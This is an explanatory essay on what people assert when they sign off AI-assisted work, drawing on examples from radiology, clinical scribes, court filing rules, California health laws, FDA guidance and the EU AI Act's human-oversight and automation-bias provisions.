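# Can people accurately attest to their role in AI-assisted decisions?

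## What a person asserts by signing off AI-assisted work

Much professional work now begins as an AI draft and takes effect only after a named person approves it, or signs off. Often that person also makes an attestation, a formal statement about their own part in the work, usually by signing a page or ticking a box. Courts, medical regulators and the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, all rely on people in this position. Whether they can accurately say what they did, what the AI did and how much it influenced them depends first on what they are asserting, which a signature alone doesn't make clear.

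*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists use AI drafts at an academic health system with twelve hospitals. When an X-ray is complete, a server generates a draft report from the image and some clinical details. Within seconds, the draft is available in a template inside the software that radiologists already use. The radiologist verifies, edits and finalizes the draft, and other doctors use the finalized report to guide treatment. A database stores the draft, the final text and the timings.

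Companies are bringing similar tools to market. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration gave this designation to an Aidoc product that drafts chest X-ray reports. The designation speeds up review but is not itself permission to sell. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same status for that company's drafting software.

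Suppose the draft describes clear lungs and an enlarged heart. The radiologist looks at the image, agrees about the lungs, changes "enlarged" to "slightly enlarged", adds a line about an old rib fracture and signs. A colleague, a patient or a court could take her signature in any of four ways:

- as an authorship claim, a statement about which ideas or text came from her and which from the AI;
- as a review claim, a statement that she checked the AI's output;
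- as an influence claim, a statement about how far the AI's output moved her judgment;
- as an acceptance of responsibility, an undertaking to answer for the result, whoever or whatever produced it.

Official usage is not limited to one of these meanings. Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, may refuse to pay for care when the record lacks a proper signature, so CMS, the agency that runs it, has had to define one. *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Knowledge is a state of mind and obligation is a commitment, and the "or" means a signature can signify either without the other. Radiologists also seem to combine the meanings. Hardner (2026) quotes an imaging industry speaker on what radiologists say about their work: "I signed this report, that is my diagnosis,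 my professional judgment."

### Authorship: where the ideas and words came from

Whether an authorship claim is true depends on how the text was produced. The line about the rib fracture came from the radiologist, the sentence about the lungs came from the software, and the sentence about the heart came from both. To report this correctly, she needs source memory. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as memory for where, when and how a person acquired something, while item memory is only memory of whether the person has encountered it before. A month later, she might remember that the report mentioned a fracture but not whether that came from her or the software's draft.

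People can misattribute work in either direction, taking the AI's contribution for their own or crediting the AI with theirs. The heart sentence is hard to attribute even for someone with an excellent memory, because it came from a mixed workflow. The person supplies one part of the work and the AI another, so "who wrote this?" has no single correct answer.

People may also be asked about AI's role after they have done the work. Zindulka and colleagues mention that journals may require authors to disclose AI assistance in manuscripts drafted before the disclosure rule existed, and that courts may ask lawyers which parts of a filing AI generated, sometimes months later.

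The US copyright application is an everyday form that asks people to claim authorship. US copyright protects only what a human created, so applicants have to separate their own material from the AI's. JD Supra's *Copyright and AI-Generated Content* says to name only human authors, briefly describe what they contributed, and enter the AI material in a field called "Material Excluded". Applicants have to disclose AI material once it is "appreciable", which means it would qualify for copyright if a human had made it, as officials explained in the U.S. Copyright Office's webinar *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023). An artist who draws a car and a deer and has AI add a forest should disclose the forest, but an artist who draws all three and uses AI only to sharpen the picture need not disclose anything. A brief general statement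 is enough, and the Office does not ask for a spreadsheet of every use.

The U.S. Copyright Office relies heavily on the applicant's word. According to its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), it refused a 2018 application because the applicant described the picture as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". It registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, because the application named a human author and did not mention that AI had generated the images. Officials asked for more information only after the applicant announced on social media that they had registered their AI artwork. They then canceled the registration and issued a new one that excludes the individual images.

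A good memory would not have settled every dispute of this kind. Knowing Machines, in *Registration of “Théâtre D’opéra Spatial”*, describes the case of Jason Allen, who used as many as 600 text prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney. The US Copyright Office refused to register it because Allen would not disclaim the AI-generated material. They disagreed about what counts as authorship, so remembering every prompt would not have helped resolve the dispute.

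### Review: what the signer did

Some institutions care little about who wrote a record. Medicare does not require a physician to document who transcribed a note. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* (2025) reports that the clinician's signature authenticates records transcribed by AI or dictation software. According to *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, from the Medicare contractor Noridian Medicare, the signature on a scribe's note affirms that the note adequately documents the care. A physician who typed none of the note can sign it truthfully if it is right, so what matters is whether the physician checked it.

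A review claim is true or false depending on whether the signer carried out the check. Of the three claims that describe something, it should be the easiest to get right, because the signer is reporting what they did deliberately and only moments ago. Most people have made review claims, and many have made false ones, such as ticking the box beside "I have read the terms and conditions" without reading them.

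An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A physician who says they reviewed the draft may have read it only for sense and grammar, or may have compared it with the conversation. In *Introducing – The AI Scribe*, UTHealth Houston gives the example of a patient who remarks that the family has been exhausted with the kids lately, which the draft turns into reported fatigue and increased stress at home. A physician will catch this error only by comparing the draft with the conversation. UTHealth Houston asks for the stricter review, in which physicians must go through the entire note and remove anything fabricated before they attest that they have "reviewed and verified" it. Its list of compliance risks includes physicians who do not truly review the note and metadata that shows rapid sign-off.

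Standard wording can misstate what a signer did. The University of Calgary suggests that clinicians write in the patient's chart that they "reviewed and edited the final note for accuracy and completeness". A clinician can paste this in without having read the note. The statement is also partly false if a clinician carefully reads a faultless draft and changes nothing, because the clinician reviewed the note but didn't edit it. A signer can also claim to have reviewed a document without any wording. Medicare lets physicians whose disability prevents them from signing use a rubber stamp, and by affixing it, according to CGS Medicare's *Medical Review Signature and Attestation Guidelines*, they certify that they have reviewed the document.

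### Influence: what moved the judgment

The radiologist might remember who wrote each line, and might have studied the image carefully, but still not know whether the draft changed her mind. Suppose she noticed a faint shadow, the draft mentioned no nodule, and she decided the shadow was a blood vessel. Whether an influence claim is true depends on whether she would have called the shadow a nodule if she had seen no draft. That situation did not happen, so she needs insight into the causes of her own judgment to make the claim accurately.

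People often make claims about how much an AI influenced their decisions. A manager might tell a rejected job applicant that the software's ranking was "only one factor," or a teacher might look at an AI's suggested grade and then say it made no difference.

The best-known reason to doubt these statements is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output more than its reliability warrants. It predates current AI and has a long record in aviation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that it is the only psychological bias the Act names. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid missed it, as when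 a radiologist overlooks a rib fracture that the AI's draft report leaves out. In a commission error, a person follows the aid when they should not, as when a radiologist signs a draft that reports pneumonia although the image shows none. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people and organizations that favor a system's output "even in the face of contradictory information".

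Automation bias is by definition excessive reliance, so relying heavily on a tool that is nearly always right is not a bias. A radiologist who lets a good AI draft correct her reading, even substantially, has done nothing wrong. An influence claim concerns how much the AI changed her judgment, while a charge of automation bias adds that the change was more than the tool's reliability justified.

Outsiders have trouble establishing either. Laux and Ruschemeier consider how anyone could prove automation bias in a legal dispute and conclude that a single decision will rarely be enough, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes several data points. The radiologist is hardly better placed, because she read this X-ray once, with the draft in front of her, and has no unaided reading to compare it with. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*,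 give attention the central role in explaining the bias. If they are right, she would have to report, among other things, what she failed to look at.

### Responsibility: an undertaking

Accepting responsibility for work is like co-signing a friend's loan. The co-signer promises to pay if the friend does not, and the promise holds whether or not the co-signer knows how the friend spent the money. An acceptance of responsibility describes nothing, so no past event could make it true or false, and giving it doesn't require memory or self-knowledge. The signer can still give it insincerely, break it later, or lack the standing to give it.

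Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". One version of the document also calls for an "Assisted-by" line with the name and version of the AI tool. The "Assisted-by" line discloses the AI's use and the "Signed-off-by" line identifies who answers for the code, but neither records how far the AI shaped the programmer's thinking.

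Readers easily take "I take full responsibility" to mean that the signer has checked the work. This undertaking gives the signer a motive to check, but it doesn't state that they have done so. In radiology, the signer may not have much choice about giving it, since legal responsibility for AI-assisted work still rests largely with physicians (AJMC, 2026).

### Three ways an attestation can be false

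In another case, the radiologist signs a longer, partly untrue statement, which says that she checked the draft against the image, wrote the findings about the heart, and reached her own conclusion.

She may be unable to tell that the draft changed her reading of the shadow, and sincerely believe it made no difference. Or she may remember that the heart finding came from the software but let the reader think it was hers, perhaps because she expects patients to trust it more that way. Or she may have signed without doing the review, because there were forty X-rays in the queue and the draft looked sensible.

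A person who signs for a review that never took place usually knows it, so failure to review often comes with concealment. The two still need separate treatment, because failure to review is a fault in the work itself. If a radiologist admits to not checking a report, the patient still has an unchecked report. A signer can also fail to review without lying, by clicking through the attestation as quickly as the report or by honestly thinking that a glance was enough. The remedies differ too. The threat of a penalty may deter a signer who conceals, but it can do nothing for one who cannot know whether the attestation is true. More time per case helps a hurried reviewer but does not stop a determined concealer.

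These cases can look the same from the outside. In the *Zarya* case, officials could establish that the application did not mention the AI-generated images. That omission is equally consistent with concealment and with the applicant not realizing that the form called for the information, since the Office published its policy on AI material only afterwards.

For the same reason, evidence about one kind of claim does not necessarily apply to another. A writer who cannot recall after a week which sentences the AI wrote may still know, ten seconds after closing a file, whether they opened it. A count of students who hid their use of AI measures their willingness to disclose it but does not show whether they could have described it accurately. Records have limits too. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Thokozile Phiri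 distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from demonstrating what it looked like: what the clinician saw, what confidence score the system displayed, and whether the clinician could still intervene. An entry marked "approved" supports only the claim that oversight occurred. The fuller record would do much to settle a review claim, but it would not show what the clinician would have decided alone.

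Whether the radiologist reviewed the image settles whether the conclusion was her own judgment only if she never looked at it. In that case the draft determined the report, and she can't truthfully claim either. If she did look, she could have studied the image for five minutes and still seen in it what the draft had told her to expect.

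## What courts and medical rules ask the signer to state

Courts and health regulators usually want the name of someone who will take responsibility for a piece of work, and sometimes they also want to know that a person checked it. They seldom ask the signer to describe what AI contributed. A phrase or two in the rule often determines which of these the signer must state.

### The lawyer's signature

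In US federal trial courts, a lawyer signs every pleading, motion and other paper, and Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11(b) sets out what the lawyer certifies by presenting it. Crushendo's *Rule 11* quotes the requirement that the lawyer's belief in the paper be "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". According to Finnegan, a law firm, the lawyer must believe that the paper has no improper purpose, that its legal assertions are not frivolous, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. A court may sanction a lawyer who breaks the rule.

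By signing, a lawyer therefore accepts responsibility for the filing and also claims to have reviewed its law and facts. If an AI tool writes an entire motion, she can sign truthfully without mentioning the tool, provided she looks up every case and confirms every fact with the client. Her certificate is probably false if she writes every word herself but looks up nothing. The standard is "reasonable under the circumstances," so a lawyer who takes over a case the day before a deadline can certify honestly after less checking than one who has had it for six months.

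Under an earlier, more literal version of the rule, a signature certified that the signer "has read the pleading, motion, or other paper", as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991) records. Rule-makers dropped those words in 1993. The case also shows how a court can test such a certificate. A directory publisher accused a competitor of copying ten listings, including errors the publisher had planted to catch copiers. A law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses and found nothing wrong in nine of the ten listings. The Court judged the signer by an objective standard, so sincere belief was no defense without a reasonable inquiry. Nobody had watched the publisher fail to check, but the failure was evident from the errors in its court filing.

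The American Bar Association, whose model ethics rules most US states adapt, applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The opinion is advisory and does not call for a certificate. It sets no single level of checking, because the right amount depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has AI summarize a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. She must still check the AI's citations and analysis before filing anything in court. Two lawyers can therefore both say "I reviewed the AI's work" after doing very different amounts of checking, and both can be following the opinion.

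The same opinion comes close to requiring an influence claim, though to the client rather than the court. Under the opinion, lawyers should consult the client when an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as an estimate of how a trial would turn out. Describing a plan to rely on the tool is easier than reporting its influence afterwards. The guidance does not cover a lawyer who looks at a chatbot's estimate out of curiosity and then, without noticing its influence, settles for less.

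### Certificates about AI

Some judges want more than the ordinary signature. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, collects examples from abroad in its interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). The 2024 local rules of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas require a party that prepares a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page, under a set heading. The judge may then direct the party to identify the parts AI helped to prepare.

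Under a 2025 order from José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing must disclose that they did, "identify precisely what portion or portions" contain generated content, name the tool and explain how they used it, and certify that they verified every citation. The first three items amount to a detailed authorship claim, and the last is a review claim.

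The authorship claim works for a lawyer who pastes in two paragraphs from a chatbot, but it fits a mixed workflow poorly. If a lawyer asks the chatbot for the strongest argument against her client's eviction and then writes it up in her own words, AI supplied the idea but perhaps none of the text. She must disclose the use, but it is hard to say what she should mark as generated. In Texas, a judge may also ask her about it later. Unless she kept her drafts, she would then have to rely on source memory, her recollection of what came from the chatbot and what came from her.

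The review claim in Judge Arteaga's order is easier to make accurately, and others can partly check it. Anyone can look up a citation, so an invented case exposes a false certificate. If all the citations are real, though, nobody can tell from the filing whether the lawyer verified them.

Courts elsewhere have different rules, according to the Council's survey. In New South Wales, Australia, an affidavit or witness statement must state that AI was not used to generate its content. The author of written submissions prepared with AI must verify that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. Singapore's courts do not require a declaration at the outset but may ask for one.

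In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a general certificate on AI use. According to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024), filers would have certified either that they used no generative AI in drafting or that all generated text, including citations and legal analysis, "has been reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". Haynes Boone's *Strench in Texas Lawbook on the Fifth Circuit* (2023) notes that the court could have struck the document or imposed sanctions if the certificate was false or missing.

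The proposed sentence does not identify the human reviewer, so a partner could sign it based on an associate's report that a paralegal did the checking. She would be attesting to a review she could not remember because she was not there. The phrase "reviewed for accuracy" also leaves unclear whether the reviewer must read each cited case or only confirm that it exists.

Public comments on the proposal were largely negative, according to a Reuters report cited in eDiscovery Today's *No Generative AI Certification Rule for 5th Circuit* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reports that more than a dozen attorneys raised concerns, including that the rule could discourage beneficial uses of AI, and that a federal judge in Texas also opposed it. A critic in Texas Lawbook called the rule largely redundant and warned of satellite litigation,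 in which the parties fight over the certificate instead of the case.

In June 2024 the court dropped the rule. Mealey's *5th Circuit Won't Adopt Special Rule For Use Of AI* (2024) reports that the court found a special rule unnecessary because of lawyers' existing duties. *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Decides Not To Adopt Its Proposed Rule* (Losey, 2024) quotes the court's warning that "I used AI" will not excuse an otherwise sanctionable offense. Lawyers' responsibility is therefore unchanged, but a certificate might have prompted a careless filer to check, and it would have given the court a specific false statement to punish if the filer had not checked.

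### Witnesses and experts in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council faced the same choice in 2026 and made different proposals for different types of document. For pleadings and written legal arguments, its interim report in February proposed no new rule as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The working group of judges and lawyers thought it would soon be difficult to tell when and how lawyers had used AI, since legal software increasingly has it built in. It feared that any statement beyond an acknowledgement of responsibility would lead to more questions and delay, and that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility onto it.

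The final report in October kept to this position. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that it made 15 recommendations and that the group rejected both a general declaration by lawyers and a general duty to identify their tools. The Council would therefore require English lawyers to accept responsibility, and would otherwise rely on their existing professional duties.

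Witnesses are different because their evidence should be in their own words. The interim report proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. This declaration is about what someone did to a text, so a lawyer who never put the statement into an AI tool could make it with some confidence, at least about her own work.

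By October the proposal had changed so that the witness would make the declaration and it would cover AI's influence. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that a witness of fact, someone who testifies about events and not as an expert, would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content. The working group stressed that it was concerned with the result of using AI, not the use itself. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) adds that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool.

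That choice makes sense because a question about mere use would also cover a witness who dictated her statement to transcription software or corrected its spelling, and neither threatens her evidence. But of the things she could be asked, she is most likely to know whether she used a tool. For example, a witness to a warehouse accident might ask a chatbot what usually causes forklift collisions, read that drivers often take corners too fast, and then write that the forklift came round the corner fast. She may have seen exactly that, or she may have seen a forklift come round a corner and filled in the speed from what she read. To make the declaration, she has to know which of these happened, even though she wrote every word herself in both cases.

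The Council had heard this worry. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* quotes its July update on the responses, which warned that AI might reshape or embellish evidence "in ways that may not be immediately apparent". The group also noted that many of these concerns predate AI and that courts have other ways to test evidence, including cross-examination. A barrister can, for example, ask a witness what she read before writing her statement. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers have complained that the wording leaves unclear what counts as influence, since even routine preparation and research might qualify.

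Expert witnesses would make a fuller and more practical disclosure. The interim report cites a 2025 survey by Bond Solon, a training company, in which 20% of 525 experts said they had used AI in their work as witnesses. An expert may properly rely on AI-generated material if the report identifies and explains it, so the declaration does not have to deny AI use. According to Legal Futures, the final proposal says the declaration should contain enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence. For example, an engineer might state that AI extracted the pressure readings from 4,000 pages of maintenance logs. The opposing engineer could then test the readings by extracting them again, without having to know how far the AI influenced the first engineer's opinion.

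At the end of 2026, these are still recommendations. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for the civil courts, would have to turn them into rules and a practice direction. Judges can act sooner in their own cases. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in early November that one judge had given this instruction, in line with the Council's recommendation.

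### Patient messages, insurance denials and clinical notes

Unlike most courts, California attaches a direct legal consequence to a person's review. Its law AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

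The provider does not have to sign anything to claim the exemption. Leaving out the notice implies that a provider reviewed the message, but the patient can't tell that this claim is being made. A message without a notice could come from a doctor who typed it, a doctor who checked an AI draft, or a clinic that is breaking the law. The statute also doesn't define "reviewed". Suppose an AI draft advises a patient to take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The draft reads well, and a nurse would find the problem only by opening the chart and seeing that the patient takes a blood thinner. If the nurse reads the message and sends it without opening the chart, it is arguable whether she has reviewed it, and therefore whether the exemption applies.

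The exemption also gives clinics a reason to interpret "review" loosely. A notice may make patients trust a message less, and clinics can leave it out if the message has been reviewed. Licensing authorities can act against violations, but they can't tell from the message itself whether a clinic left out the notice without adequate review.

Another California law, SB 1120, also took effect in January 2025. It covers health insurers that use AI to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

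This requirement is stricter than AB 3030's because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. A physician who denies back surgery after reading only the software's summary has not met it. The law also prohibits the software from supplanting the provider's decision-making, and a claim of review is not enough to show compliance with that rule. A physician might open the full file with the software's recommendation to deny at the top, read everything and agree. She would have reviewed and considered what the law lists, but whether the software supplanted her decision depends on how much it influenced her. An insurer can more easily show that she approved the denial than that she would have reached it alone.

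Federal rules for hospitals that treat Medicare patients require the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service to authenticate each entry in the medical record, with a date and time. This identifies who is responsible for the entry, but the rules do not require a separate statement about AI, who wrote the words, or how carefully the clinician read them.

Any more specific claim usually comes from the employer or the software. A clinician at UTHealth Houston attests to having "reviewed and verified" the AI scribe's draft, while a clinician elsewhere may simply sign. If both skim identical drafts in ten seconds and miss an invented symptom, they have treated their patients equally badly, but only the first has clearly made a false statement about verifying the note. Stricter wording makes a false attestation easier to prove, but it may not make clinicians read more carefully.

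### Software that a clinician can review

The US Food and Drug Administration is also concerned with human review, but it examines the software rather than the person using it. Its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), interprets a 2016 law that excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. Software that meets them is exempt from regulation as a device, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

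The fourth criterion, in the statutory text that the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes, is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them. This tests what the developer intends and makes possible, and does not require the doctor to attest to anything. A program that suggests an antibiotic and displays the guideline and lab results behind the suggestion can pass even if a particular doctor accepts every suggestion without looking at the guideline or results.

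Developers meet the criterion by supplying information. According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says that the 2022 guidance seemed to set disclosure requirements that were "virtually impossible to meet", and that developers could not see how to explain enough without revealing proprietary information.

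National Law Review reports that under the 2026 guidance the FDA will also consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a doctor can independently review the software's recommendation. An emergency physician with thirty seconds to choose a drug cannot study a validation summary, however clear it is. But the agency has become more lenient about software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. Hooper Lundy notes that the FDA will not enforce device requirements against such software. A doctor who sees one option has less to compare it with than a doctor who sees a list.

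The exclusion does not cover the radiologist's drafting tool, because the 2016 law still classifies software that analyzes medical images as a device. When deciding whether other software qualifies, the FDA asks whether the clinician could check the recommendation, though she may never do so. It leaves hospitals, licensing boards and courts to determine whether she did.

### The records these rules require

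A process record is a log, made during the work, of what the AI produced and what the person did with it. None of these rules expressly requires one for each piece of work. A name or the attestation itself satisfies most of them.

| Rule or proposal | Kind of claim | Record required |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11(b) | Review of law and facts; responsibility | Signed paper with contact details |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Responsibility; influence, to the client, for significant decisions | None specified |
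| Northern District of Texas | Authorship | Notice on first page; list of parts if the judge asks |
| Judge Arteaga's order | Authorship; review of citations | Disclosure and certificate |
| Fifth Circuit proposal (dropped) | Authorship; review | Certificate |
| Civil Justice Council: lawyers | Responsibility | Name on the document |
| Civil Justice Council: witnesses of fact | Authorship; influence | Declaration |
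| Civil Justice Council: experts | Authorship; influence on content | Declaration detailed enough to test |
| AB 3030 | Review, implied by the missing notice | None of the review |
| SB 1120 | Review; influence, implied | Insurer's written policies on the software; none of what the reviewer read |
| Hospital notes under Medicare | Responsibility; review where local wording adds it | Authenticated entry with date and time |
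| FDA guidance | None from the clinician | Developer's information about the software |

Some records kept for other purposes could help support an attestation. A lawyer who bills by the hour may have a time entry for checking an AI draft. Hospitals must log activity in their electronic record systems to protect patients' privacy, and those logs may show when a physician opened a draft and when she signed it. But a clinic that relies on the AB 3030 exemption does not have to check its claims of review against its logs.

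Under the rules for England's business and property courts, a lawyer may draft a witness's trial statement but should take its content from the record or notes of what the witness said. In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council's working group recognised that AI-assisted statements could mislead unless someone had to keep the notes or a recording of the interview, and it came close to recommending that requirement. With a recording, a court could compare the witness's first account with the statement she signed, instead of depending on her memory of what changed.

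## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and data protection law

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use an AI system before anyone signs off on its output. For systems it classes as high-risk, it requires arrangements for human oversight and logs of what the system did. European data protection law protects people when software makes an important decision about them with no real human involvement. Neither law sets out a statement for the overseer to sign, but a firm that has to prove a person was in charge may have little evidence except that person's word.

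### What Article 14 requires

AI can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and asylum. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by those laws, such as a lift, can also qualify.

Article 14 places its duties on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments from July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organization that uses it) to take, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

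Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applicants and assigns a recruiter to oversee it. The provider must supply the software in a form that enables her, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it, so that she notices if it starts giving every graduate of one university a zero;
- "remain aware" of automation bias;
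- interpret its output correctly, for instance by knowing whether a score of 70 is a percentage or a rank;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

An inspector could check most of this by asking the recruiter to explain a score, override it and stop the program. Remaining aware of a bias is harder to check because it is a continuing state of mind. The inspector would also learn only that she can override a score, not whether she considered doing so for a particular applicant.

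Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article does not define "separately". Two people might each study the images alone, or the second might look at them knowing that the first agreed. Even if they work alone, both know the software has reported a match.

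The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because these are among the fields where governments have most use for the technology.

The provider's duties under Article 14 concern what the system enables the recruiter and the officers to do. The article does not require them to report on their own role in a decision, such as how much a score influenced the recruiter.

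These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. There is therefore no enforcement record to show how strictly authorities will read "effectively".

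### What deployers must do and keep

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer that deploys a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The employer must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace, and tell applicants that they are subject to it.

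Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can trace how they functioned and spot risks. For most systems, it sets out what the logs are for and lets the provider choose which events to record. For remote biometric identification, the logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

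This falls well short of a full process record. A log could show that two named officers confirmed a match at 14:03 without showing whether the second officer looked at the face. Hiring software might log only its scores, or it might also log when a recruiter opened an application and when she rejected it. Only the second kind of log would help check her claim that she reviewed the application.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If an applicant first suspects unfair treatment after eight months, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log.

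Overseers' accounts matter when a regulator or court asks whether oversight took place. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advised deployers before the delay that they would have to show evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system. The employer in the example could produce a training certificate, a written policy and the log. But if the log shows that the recruiter had the application open for two minutes and then accepted the software's score, any account of what she considered in that time would have to come from her.

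The recruiter may not be a neutral witness, because saying that she barely looked exposes both her and her employer to blame. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) describe oversight as a way to hold people answerable for unfair outcomes, since nobody can hold an AI system liable. They conclude that the Act only partly supports this kind of accountability. The Act does not set out who is liable when something goes wrong, and among other gaps, they note that it lacks provisions on organizational oversight and on how long oversight should last. Naming an overseer is still useful because it identifies someone to question, even when her answers are unreliable.

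### The automation-bias clause

Article 14 includes a duty to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that the article is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly, and they doubt that the duty falls on the right party.

Article 14 gives the duty to the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions. But automation bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where the deployer controls how many applications the recruiter handles in an hour, how tired she is and whether anyone holds her accountable for mistakes. Psychologists count all of these among the likely causes. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty. They base this on their reading of Article 26, which requires deployers to give overseers the necessary training and support but does not mention automation bias.

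They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify. A provider could add a pop-up that warns "You may rely on this system too much", and the recruiter could dismiss it forty times a day. They consider this insufficient because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider has to find out whether its measures work. A strong warning may also lead overseers to reject good advice, and the resulting errors would harm both the employer and the applicants.

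Proving a breach would be difficult because awareness is an internal state, although courts do decide on internal states such as criminal intent. Laux and Ruschemeier consider using the occurrence of automation bias as evidence that a provider or deployer failed in its duty. Re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would give more than a single decision to judge from, but it would probably cost too much. Psychologists might one day offer a standard test for susceptibility to automation bias, though they still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious social bias predicts behavior.

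The remaining option is expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers learned about the bias and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention. A rejection four seconds after the score appeared would count against a claim of careful review. A delay of four minutes would be consistent with careful review, but the overseer could also have been doing something else. This evidence does not depend on the overseer's memory or honesty, but it mostly concerns overseers' working conditions and attentiveness, and is weaker evidence of what changed a particular judgment.

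Calling a decision biased also requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. The provider's documentation defines a result as unfair if a minority group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result fails the provider's test. The recruiter sees these figures but still approves the list.

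She may have deferred to the software, or she may have reasoned that one more woman would have made the numbers equal and that the gap means little with so few applicants. European discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold, so her approval doesn't show which of these happened. If she says she thought it over and found the list fair, the figures can't disprove it.

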